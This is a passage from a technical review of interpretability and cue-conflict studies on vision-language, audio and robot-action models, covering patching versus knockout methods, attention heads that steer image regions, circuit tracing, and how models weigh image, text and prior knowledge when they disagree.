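Further training can reduce these networks' dependence on the gate. When Serra and colleagues kept the end-of-image token blocked during further training, the models learned to pass the information through other tokens, and performance with the token blocked approached the normal level. They suggest three possible causes for the gate: training to generate images, training from scratch on both kinds of data, and an image tokenizer that captures local detail more than meaning. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no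 gate, so training to generate images can't be sufficient. Chameleon and Emu3 share the other two causes, so comparing only these models can't separate their effects. A model with a text-aligned encoder that trained on images from the start, as some "native" models now do, might or might not have a gate.

### Two routes in the same model

In models without a gate, visual information can still take different routes. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B three kinds of task: naming an object, locating one object relative to another, and locating an object within the image. The tasks used simple coloured shapes and natural images, and had one-word answers. The researchers made pairs of images by changing or moving a shape, swapping in an image of another object, or mirroring the image so that left became right.

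In the main test, Salazar and colleagues replaced the question tokens' vectors at every layer with those from a run on the other image, and left the visual tokens alone. The question tokens then supported one answer and the visual tokens another, so the model's answer showed which it was using. When the model named objects, its answer matched the visual tokens every time with shapes and in 97% of cases with natural images. When it related two objects, its answer matched the question tokens in 98% of cases with shapes and 91% with natural images. When it gave the position of one object, its answer matched the visual tokens with shapes but the question tokens with natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene, the model has to pick out the object before it can work out its position.

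The prompt can also change the route. When the instruction listed the permitted answers, the route for object naming shifted towards the question tokens, with almost no change in accuracy. Rewording the question without changing the task or the answer format did not cause this shift. A route traced with multiple-choice questions may therefore not hold for open-ended ones.

The task-dependent pattern also appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. In the 32B model, the answer always followed the visual tokens when the task was to name an object, and followed the question tokens over 99% of the time when it was to relate two objects.

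### A blocked model may take another route

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts, and for object naming the results seem to contradict the patching. They then replaced the image with random noise and supplied only the question's vectors from a run with the real image. The table sets the three tests side by side for Qwen3-VL-4B, with knockouts as changes in percentage points:

| Task | Answers that followed the question tokens | Last position can't read the image | Question can't read the image | Accuracy with noise and copied question vectors |
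|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Naming, natural images | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relation, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100% |
| Relation, natural images | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Position, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Position, natural images | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

Patching suggests that the model names objects by reading the visual tokens directly. But it performs just as well when that route is blocked, because the question tokens also contain enough information about the image to give the answer (last column). The model normally follows the visual tokens when the two disagree, but it can use the information in the question tokens when the direct route is blocked.

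The study's central warning is that interventions that remove or block something can show "what models could do rather than what they normally do." A knockout tests whether the model needs a route, and a model with a spare route can do without the one it normally uses. A researcher who ran only the knockout would conclude that the direct route plays no part in naming objects, but the patching shows that it does. Corrupting the image has a similar problem. Noise removes the competing signal from the visual tokens, so the question tokens can determine an answer they otherwise wouldn't.

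Text-only language models also have backup circuits, but in earlier studies these compensated for only part of the loss, while here they compensate for almost all of it. The common rule that blocking a true route must make the answer fail is therefore too strict. Salazar and colleagues recommend combining three tests: patching between two real images to find the route in use, knockouts to test whether the model needs it, and patching into a corrupted image to test whether the question tokens are enough on their own.

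Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked the special markers that chat models place around the question, such as the one that opens the model's turn. They mention that information might pass through these markers when the last position is cut off from the question. The same could happen when it is cut off from the image, so some of the apparent fallback may be a third route, through the markers. The findings on Chameleon and Emu3 are a reason not to rule this out.

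The choice of score also matters. For the position of a shape, the noise test gave 100% accuracy but a restoration score of only 0.08. The patched model's top prediction was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. That was not one of the four permitted answers, but among those four the model always ranked the correct one highest. Anyone who looked only at the restoration score would have wrongly concluded that the question tokens lacked the information.

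### The LLaVA models look different

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, CVPR 2025), an influential earlier study, concluded that visual information always goes through the question. The study applied knockouts to four LLaVA models on six types of question and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as −75%. The question tokens took in general information about the whole image in the lower layers, then information about the objects that the question was about in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the last position took the result from the question tokens.

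Salazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the method, since a knockout can miss a route that has a backup. The questions may also have contributed. Three of the six question types listed the options, as in "wood or metal?", and listing options pushed Qwen3-VL towards the question tokens.

But the models probably differ too. In Salazar and colleagues' appendix, blocking the flow of information from the image to the question cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its accuracy without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by half a point. Neither knockout lowered accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B. So LLaVA either uses the route through the question to name shapes or can't switch to the direct route when the first is blocked. Either way, Zhang and colleagues' account fits the family they studied better than it fits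 the newer models.

The direct route can even make answers less accurate. On one set of natural images, blocking it raised InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy at locating an object from 27.6% to 41.2%.

### How late visual information arrives

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that models process the text first and retrieve visual information only in the last layers. They mainly tested PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, but also a larger PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL-2B, using 100 to 200 samples per analysis. A similarly titled abstract for ICLR 2026, *Process-then-Retrieve*, calls this delay a primary reason the language prior can override what an image shows.

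In their patching experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the same run. The output barely changed when they did this with visual tokens (a divergence of 0.20, where 0 means no change), but changed greatly with text tokens (34.23). They conclude that the visual tokens stay much the same throughout the network, so late layers can still retrieve information from them. But the output would also barely change if the last layers had stopped reading the visual tokens. Copying the same early vectors into the middle layers had a larger effect (0.89), which fits that explanation better. Patching in visual tokens from a different image would have distinguished the two explanations. The large effect for text is unsurprising because the text positions included the last one, where the model was forming its answer.

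The attention figures are no more conclusive. The last position gave each visual token an average weight of 0.0002 to 0.0009 in most layers, with a peak of 0.0013 at layer 16, while each text token got about 0.005. But with the stated 1,024 visual tokens, an average of 0.0005 adds up to about half of all attention, and the peak adds up to 133%, so either the averages or the number of tokens must be wrong for this experiment. Disabling the 20 heads that attended most to the image lowered the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66%, but question answering stayed at 68%.

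The idea of a delay has better support in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compared image and text versions of the same tasks and found that different parts of the model handle them. The image vectors came to resemble their text counterparts only in later layers, too late to influence the positions that follow effectively. Copying those later vectors back into earlier layers closed a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, on average. This improvement is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because many interventions damage a network but few improve it by accident.

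The order of the processing stages is much more reliable than the exact layers where they occur. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained a probe at each layer to identify dog breeds from the vector at the last position, then changed the prompt's wording to see at which layers the probes stopped working. They found four stages in LLaVA-1.5: taking in the image (layers 1–4), combining it with the wording (5–11), settling on an answer (12–15) and formatting it (16 onwards). Qwen2-VL had the same stages, but used fewer layers for the image and more for reasoning. The evidence for these stages comes only from probes, without any intervention inside the model.

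### Where text in an image enters

Written words in an image make a useful test case, because an attacker can hide instructions there. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, took photographs with signs, labels or screens and digitally painted over the writing. At each layer, they subtracted the vectors for the edited image from those for the original. They then found the few directions $u_i$ along which these differences varied most, and removed them from the running model:

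$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

If the model can no longer read the writing, that layer depended on those directions. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest effect on photographs of everyday scenes came halfway through the network, where accuracy at reading fell by 69.6 points. Steinberg and Gal link the location to architecture. Qwen3-VL adds visual features at several layers of the language model, while Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 add them only at the input and showed the largest effect early on. Their results on other datasets make this link look weak. The table gives the depth of the largest drop, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output:

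| Model | Everyday scenes | OCRBench (mixed text) | InfoVQA (infographics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50% | 83% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Phi-4 | 25% | 3% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6% | 6% | 49% |

The two Qwen models have the same design, but their results differ on every dataset. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that the peak moves with the kind of text, but stress that removing directions learned from everyday scenes still impaired reading on the other two datasets. Because they removed the directions from both visual and text positions, the result shows the depth at which losing the information impairs reading most, which is not necessarily where the information passes from the image to the text.

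The effect varies even more in how specific it is to text. Removing five directions in layers 17–19 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 2 points but raised counting accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7%, perhaps because the written words had been interfering with counting. In InternVL3.5, removing a single direction at layer 2 cut spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%, so that direction carries much more than text. Steinberg and Gal also disabled the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended most selectively to written words. This lowered reading accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 points when they disabled 93 random heads.

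### Heads that choose the region

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for the heads that decide which part of an image a model describes. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head scored highly if its attention moved to the panel in question:

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Here $A_{k,k}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. They took the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, redirected all of their image attention to one panel, and asked for the main action in the strip. An AI judge matched each answer to one of the six panels and picked the intended one 83.1% of the time. With random other heads, the figure was 14.6%, slightly below chance. With every head redirected, it was 0.9% because the model produced gibberish, which rules out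 the idea that redirecting more heads simply strengthens the effect. On photographs, redirecting the top heads to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

In another experiment, they switched the target panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing, and changed attention only at the positions of newly written words. The order of the descriptions followed the schedule closely (a rank correlation of 0.87). The question's tokens had been processed normally, so the model must have drawn the new content from the image after processing the question. This extends the evidence for the direct route to long descriptions, which Salazar and colleagues didn't test. But the fallback warning still applies, because forcing the model into this state shows only that it can work this way. Better evidence for normal use is that, without intervention, the same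 heads' attention moved from panel to panel in step with the text.

Gandikota and Bau found weaker results in some other models. Redirection reached 60 to 73% in the other sizes of Qwen3-VL and in Qwen2-VL, Ovis1.5 and InternVL3.5, but only 39% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 8% in Bunny-3B. The three weak models kept their vision encoder frozen during training, while the others trained it along with the language model. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that this explains the gap. That is plausible because Ovis and Bunny start from the same encoder, but the two models also differ in other ways. Gandikota and Bau also say the LLaVA models have no comparable mechanism. That may be too strong for LLaVA-1.5, since 39% is well above the 14% reached with its other heads.

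These heads perform only one step. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 heads that read the region about to be described, and 23 of them were in Gandikota and Bau's top 100. Of 16 heads that pass information on, only 4 were, and of 16 that determine the language of the answer, none. Heads of these other kinds don't stand out by looking at the region, so a search based on attention to the image misses them. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, presented at ICML 2026, also traces the link between a phrase and an image region to a small set, about 1.7 to 2.6% of heads. (The heads that settle conflicts between an image and prior knowledge call for tests with conflicting inputs.)

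### Tracing individual features

Knockouts and patches usually treat a whole group of vectors as one unit. Circuit tracing tries to name what is inside them. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to Gemma-3-4B. In each layer, they replaced the small network that works on one position at a time with a transcoder, which imitates its output using a large dictionary of features, of which at most 48 are active at once. They then held the attention weights fixed and calculated how much each feature $s$ contributed to each later feature or output word $t$:

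$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

A feature's contribution to a target is its activation multiplied by its weight towards that target. If a feature for a red disc has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards "Mars", it contributes 1.5. People then inspected the features, grouped those with similar roles and drew the result as a circuit.

To test one circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the ones they had found for Earth. The later features and the output changed to match Earth. Another circuit may explain why the model miscounts a hand with six fingers. Features for "hand" strongly activate "five", which outweighs the weaker signal for six. Features that combine an object's appearance with its meaning emerged only around layer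 20 of 34. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar method to link the nouns and adjectives of captions to small regions of the image.

This method gives more detail than any other here, but its results are less certain. Yang and colleagues tested their circuits on the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original, and judged the changes by eye. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show what information a head carried but not why the head attended to that part of the image. It also takes a lot of compute. Training the transcoders took eight high-end GPUs about 60 hours, and working out what the features in a single graph respond to took another 20 GPU-hours.

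### What carries over to other models

The finding that the route depends on the task has the broadest support, with evidence from three model families and sizes up to 32 billion parameters. All three families build on pretrained language models, and the tests covered only short answers, so the evidence does not extend to models trained from scratch or to long reasoning. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the route through the question can serve as a backup, while in LLaVA-1.5 it looks more like the main route.

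In Serra and colleagues' study, the four models that started from a language model all spread visual information over many tokens, while Chameleon and Emu3 have the single gate. Steerable gaze heads are strong in several recent model families and weak in the older LLaVA models, which many interpretability studies still use. The circuits for Mars and for six-fingered hands come from Gemma-3-4B alone.

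Layer numbers hardly carry over, because they change with the language model, the dataset and even model size within one family. A researcher who wants to intervene at the layer where vision enters has to find that layer again for each model and task, starting by patching between pairs of real images and using the prompt format that people will use in practice.

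## Measuring which source wins when image and text disagree

Tracing can show how the colour of a banana reaches the answer, but not how much weight it has relative to other evidence. Measuring that weight takes many cases in which the image and the text disagree. Removing the image can't reveal it, because that leaves no image evidence to weigh against the text.

The image can conflict with a sentence in the prompt or with the language prior, and a model may handle these conflicts quite differently. In one study described below, six models often copied a sentence that contradicted the image, but mostly followed the image when it conflicted with what they had learned about the colour of bananas.

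### The ideal weight

Psychologists developed this method, called cue conflict, to study how people combine their senses. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge an object's height by sight and touch while the two disagreed slightly. People relied mostly on sight when the view was clear, and shifted to touch as the experimenters added visual noise. Their judgments were close to those of an ideal observer, which combines the two estimates to minimize average error.

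Let $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ be the typical error when reading the image alone and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ the typical error from the text alone. Assume that both readings are right on average and that their errors are independent. If the image gets weight $w$ and the text gets $1 - w$, the average squared error of the combined answer is $w^2 \sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + (1-w)^2 \sigma_{\text{text}}^2$. This is smallest when

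$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}$$

Suppose a model has to estimate where a marker lies on a line from 0 to 1. Its typical error is 0.10 using only the image and 0.05 using only the text. The ideal weight on the image is $100/(100 + 400) = 0.2$. If the image estimate is 0.60 and the text estimate is 0.50, the ideal answer is $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.52$.

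To compare a model with this ideal, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Give the model each source alone, many times, and measure its typical errors.
2. Calculate the ideal weight from those errors.
3. Give it both sources with a small disagreement between them, and fit how its answers depend on each value. The coefficient for the image is the observed weight.
4. Repeat with blurrier images and vaguer sentences, and plot the observed weights against the ideal ones.

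Without step 4, a model that always gave the image a weight of 0.2 would look ideal in the example, even though it would give a sharper image too little weight. A slope of 1 in the plot means that the weight changes with reliability as much as it should, and a slope of 0 means that it does not change with reliability at all.

An average weight can still be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the model blends the two sources or switches between them. Suppose the observed weight on the image is 0.3. The model might blend them and answer 0.53 every time. Or it might copy 0.50 from the text on 70% of trials and read 0.60 off the image on the other 30%, which also averages 0.53. With the typical errors above, blending gives an error of $\sqrt{0.3^2 \times 0.10^2 + 0.7^2 \times 0.05^2} = 0.046$, slightly better than the 0.05 from the text alone. Switching gives $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.10^2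 + 0.7 \times 0.05^2} = 0.069$, which is worse than ignoring the image. A tester should therefore look at the individual answers as well as the fitted weight.

### Six models and a marker on a line

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran this test on six open models. Each image showed a red marker on a ruled line, at one of six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position either exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", at one of six levels of precision. They ran 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations. On the conflict trials, the image and the sentence disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10.

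A range is not a measurement with a bell-shaped error, because it makes every value inside equally likely and rules out every value outside. Xie and Alanwar therefore calculated the ideal weight in two ways:

| Model | Slope, treating the sentence as a range | Slope, treating it as a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
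| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable. None adjusted as much as the stricter ideal requires, though the best two met the less strict one. The range version of the ideal seems better because it matches what the sentence means.

The slopes don't show that the models combined the two sources. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, so much of the adjustment may have come from copying the text less often. Some copying is reasonable, since an ideal observer would stay very close to the text when it states an exact value and the image is a blur. The task also makes copying easy, because the sentence contains digits while the marker's position has to be estimated. But when both sources were at their clearest, Qwen3-VL-32B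 relied too much on the image, giving it 0.70 of the weight although the sentence stated the exact value.

Removing the ruler made the image much harder to read. Five of the models then almost stopped using it, giving it an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, although it still contained some information and the ideal weight was 0.02 to 0.20.

Xie and Alanwar add several cautions. The weights shift with the wording of the prompt. Four of the six models share a Qwen language model, and the two that don't were also the worst at reading the ruler, so the table can't separate the effect of the language model from the effect of poor visual perception. The image value also lay outside the stated range on 39% of conflict trials. A person might reasonably decide that one source was wrong and stop averaging, although the prompt said that both described the same marker.

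### Do models blend evidence or pick a side?

Most real questions have no answer halfway between what the image shows and what the text says. If a passage describes a gray sky and the photograph shows a blue one, the model has to choose one color, but the probabilities it gives each color can still reflect both sources. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested models on 2,765 such conflicts about documents, photographs and street scenes. The researchers blurred the image and replaced words in the passage with random ones, again with six levels of each.

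They measured preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by that of the image's answer. Positive values favour the text and negative ones the image. Their model predicts the preference when both sources are present, $s$, from measurements with one source at a time:

$$s = \beta_T \, e_T + \beta_V \, e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the preference with neither passage nor image. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage alone and the image alone shift this preference, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives to these shifts when it has both.

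A model can favour the text even when it gives images more weight, if the text is stronger evidence. Suppose a clear passage shifts the log-odds of the text's answer by $+4$ and a blurry image shifts them by $-2$, with weights of 0.5 for text and 0.8 for images and no prior preference. The result is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.4$, or a 60% chance of the text's answer. Earlier studies reported a "blind faith in text" because models so often went with the passage, and Barua and colleagues attribute this largely to the passages being stronger evidence.

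They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted preferences on new examples, in cells of the grid where both could be. The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) that each rule predicted:

| Model | Follow the more confident source | Add both shifts, unweighted | Add both shifts, with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
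| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The weighted sum fit best for every model, and adding a term for interaction between the sources barely changed the fit. Barua and colleagues conclude that models blend evidence from both sources rather than relying only on the stronger one. The comparison slightly favors the weighted sum, which had two fitted parameters while the switching rule had none. The unweighted sum also had none, and it beat switching by only about 0.03 in three of the four models. A switching rule with fitted weights would have been a stronger alternative to test against.

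These results are compatible with the copying in the marker task. A model may combine the evidence in its probabilities and still output the most likely string, which is often a number already in the prompt.

The same model can favour the image or the text depending on how legible the image is. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on scanned documents and towards the text on street scenes. The mildest blur reversed its preference on the documents, where the answer depends on fine print. A statement such as "this model follows the text 80% of the time" therefore means little without the type of image and how clear it was.

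### Pictures that contradict general knowledge

To make the image conflict with the language prior, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, producing purple bananas and green stop signs, and put a box around each. They asked six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" On clean images, the models reported the pictured colour 64 to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For nouns with no typical colour, such as "car", naming the object had no effect on this probability or raised it slightly.

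Naming the object in the question lowered the image's share by 6 to 12% in relative terms on clean images, and by 10 to 36% on faded ones. Fading the colour made the word matter more in five of the six models. The drop measures the effect of the word, not of the whole prior, since a model that recognises the purple fruit as a banana can use its prior without being given the name. Xie and Alanwar also tried to calculate an ideal balance between prior and image, but abandoned the attempt because the calculation failed on objects without a typical colour, where the prior shouldn't matter.

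Vankadaru and DuTell measured both influences in the eleven open models of their study. They kept only conflicts where the model gave the expected answer when it had no image, then fitted

$$\log \frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a \log \tau - b \, \pi + c$$

where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, $\pi$ is how strongly the model preferred the expected answer without an image, and $c$ is a constant. Both $a$ and $b$ were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they were 0.31 and 0.22. With natural logarithms, a blur of 3 pixels then halves the odds that the image wins, and each extra unit of prior preference lowers them by about 20%. The effects simply add, so blur does similar damage whether the prior is weak or strong.

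Models followed the image in 64 to 82% of these conflicts when it was clean. But clarity and prior strength explain only 3 to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so the formula describes a tendency and can't predict a particular answer. Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the blur test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and clarity mattered for those models too.

The researchers also found that blurring an image at full size can make a model appear insensitive to image clarity when it isn't. Some models shrink every image to a fixed size, which removes most of a light blur before the image reaches the encoder. For three models, the measured effect of clarity was near zero when the researchers blurred the full-size image, and 0.31 to 0.33 when they blurred it after shrinking.

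Models sometimes follow the image even when the question is about what is usually true. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) tested three models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models named the colour in the picture 82 to 84% of the time. When asked what colour most strawberries are, they were right 84 to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 38 to 47% with a recoloured one. The models evidently had information about the usual colour but often gave the pictured colour instead.

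### Attention heads that settle the conflict

Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer to compare the two answers. When the question was about most strawberries, "red" often became more likely than the picture's colour in the middle to late layers, then less likely in the final ones. When the question was about this strawberry, the picture's colour was usually more likely from the middle layers onward. They also averaged the difference between the model's vectors under the two questions. Adding this average difference to the model's vectors as it ran switched an average of 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture.

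Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They used the same recoloured pictures with two questions, one about "this strawberry here" and one about what colour a strawberry is "usually", and kept only cases where the model answered both correctly. They then copied each head's output at the last position from one run to the other, one head at a time. In five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, and most of those were in the second half of the network.

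Switching off the heads that promoted the swapped-in answer changed 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the "this" answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a model answers from the image by default and needs these heads to answer from general knowledge. They found most of the same heads with stranger pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable cases in that test.

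The size of the imbalance depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads. They compared two runs with the same image but different questions, so the search was more likely to pick heads that respond to a word like "usually". When Lietzow and colleagues instead kept the question fixed and changed the image, they found heads that, when switched off, changed up to 41% of the "this" answers. Their main experiment explains how a model correctly answers a question about general knowledge, but it doesn't show that the same heads cause the error when somebody asks about the green banana in the image and the model answers "yellow".

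Vankadaru and DuTell studied that kind of error by picking the 20 heads that did most to raise the image's answer at the last position. In seven of eight types of architecture, removing these heads switched the answer from the image's to the prior's in 4 to 25% of the cases the image had won, always more than removing random heads did. Tripling their contribution corrected only 12 to 33% of the cases the prior had won. The same heads also mattered when image and prior agreed, so a wrong "yellow" seems to come from the ordinary process of reading an image rather than from a special mechanism for conflicts.

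The studies seem to disagree about timing. Golovanevsky and colleagues saw the prior's answer appear before the image's answer, while in Lietzow and colleagues' patching experiments the visual answer could take over at earlier layers than the prior. The choice of cases may explain much of this. When the question is what colour most strawberries are, a late flip to the picture's colour gives a wrong answer, and Lietzow and colleagues excluded every case with a wrong answer. The difference between the logit lens and patching may explain the rest.

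In another patching study, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) copied vectors from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Copying every position at a middle layer changed 60 to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the object's usual colour. That is expected, because copying every position amounts to swapping the photographs. But copying only the image positions worked nearly as well in most models, and copying only the text positions did almost nothing, so the colour was still in the visual tokens at that depth.

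### Voices that contradict the words

Models that take in sound face a similar conflict between what a person says and how they say it. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) built VoxParadox, a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the two disagree. In some clips, a young adult's voice says the speaker is elderly, and a multiple-choice question asks for the speaker's age. Other questions cover emotion, pitch, intonation and the number of speakers.

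Twelve models gave the answer that fits the voice 15% of the time on average, with a range of 6 to 31%. They gave the answer stated in the words 64% of the time. Since most questions have four options, 15% is below chance, so the models were not merely failing to hear the voice. The words were steering them to a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o Audio scored 9% and followed the words on 82% of clips. (The frontier models of late 2026 are not in the set.)

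Pang and colleagues then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves features such as pitch and loudness. GPT-4o Audio's score rose from 9% to 44%, so it could evidently use something in the voice once the words no longer contradicted it. But 44% is still low, so the words were only part of the problem. Probes at successive layers also pointed to two causes: some information about the voice faded inside the audio encoder and at its connection to the language model, and some of what survived went unused.

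Pang and colleagues raised Audio Flamingo 3's score from 17% to 65% by letting it draw on several layers of its audio encoder and training it further, on the same kind of conflict, to prefer answers that fit the voice. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that in six audio models, without training, neither amplifying the audio signal nor copying later vectors back into earlier layers restored answers based on the voice. The copying also failed on the task other researchers had designed it for, so its failure is weak evidence about the cause.

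### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In these policies, the text is often the neglected source. Xie and Alanwar tested one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, over 21,350 episodes in LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, and then tested another, π0.5, over 5,400 episodes. They started each conflict episode with the usual arrangement for one task but gave the instruction for another task possible in the same scene.

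The parts of LIBERO differ in how much the instruction adds to what the image shows. In LIBERO-Goal, one scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can recognise the task from the layout. In LIBERO-Spatial, all tasks share one goal, so swapping instructions between tasks would not change the goal.

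| | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT completes the swapped-in task | 97% | 0–1% | – |
| π0.5 completes the swapped-in task | 97% | 28% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT completes the intended task when the instruction is gibberish or missing | 10–13% | 97–100% | 61–64% |
| π0.5 completes the intended task when the instruction is gibberish or missing | 7–12% | 62–72% | 76–79% |

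OpenVLA-OFT follows language almost perfectly when it needs the instruction to identify the task, but ignores it when the layout alone is enough. A single version trained on all parts of LIBERO scored 98% on Goal and 0% on Object, so the difference wasn't just a result of using separately trained versions. On Object, π0.5 remained somewhat sensitive to the instruction. It completed the swapped-in task in 28% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 30%, but completed neither in the remaining 42%.

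Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, offer a possible reason for those failures. They moved objects or requested different ones in five LIBERO-Object tasks, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the scene's usual target regardless of the instruction. Three related policies, including π0.5, mostly went to where the requested object had been during training, even if something else was now there. These three used the instruction to recall a place instead of finding the object in the image. If π0.5 did this in Xie and Alanwar's test, it would often have gone to the wrong object and completed neither task.

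The image still had some influence on π0.5. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved an object, the attention from its name in the instruction followed it to the new place, yet the arm reached the object in only 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the instruction cut this to 0, while blocking direct attention to the instruction from the tokens that produce movements raised it to 64. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with this direct route blocked. The direct route therefore pulls the arm towards the remembered place, but the effect is only noticeable when the object has moved. Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 17% to 41%.

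A policy can react to an instruction without understanding it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) corrupted the instructions for π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and measured how far the predicted movements departed from recorded demonstrations. Both policies reacted strongly when the instruction was missing or when "left" was changed to "right". They reacted comparatively little to more abstract wording, which is desirable, but they also reacted comparatively little to the names of objects that weren't in the scene, which is a problem. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their method can locate where language affects movement but can't establish that the policy has interpreted the language correctly.

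### Weak perception, strong priors or redundant training data

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a model neglects a source. It may perceive the source poorly, its language prior may be too strong, or its training data may have made the source redundant. These can all be true at once, because the first two describe what goes wrong inside the trained model and the third describes how training shaped it.

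Researchers should rule out weak perception before calling a low weight a bias, because even an ideal observer gives little weight to a source it can barely read. Perception is the problem for some audio models, and changing how they weight sound against text could not fix it. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested models on neutral sentences spoken by people who were or weren't in pain. All the models scored at chance, even with twenty examples to learn from, though they were nearly perfect when the speaker put the pain into words.

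For recoloured objects, poor perception explains much less. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared cases where ten models named the colour in the picture with cases where they gave the object's usual colour. For each group, they measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for the recoloured image and those for the ordinary one. In eight of the ten models, the average distances for the two groups were within 10% of each other. Distance alone doesn't show that the vectors encode colour, but probes also recovered the changed property about equally well in both groups. This is evidence that the vectors encoded the new colour even when the model gave the wrong answer, though it doesn't show that the model could have used it.

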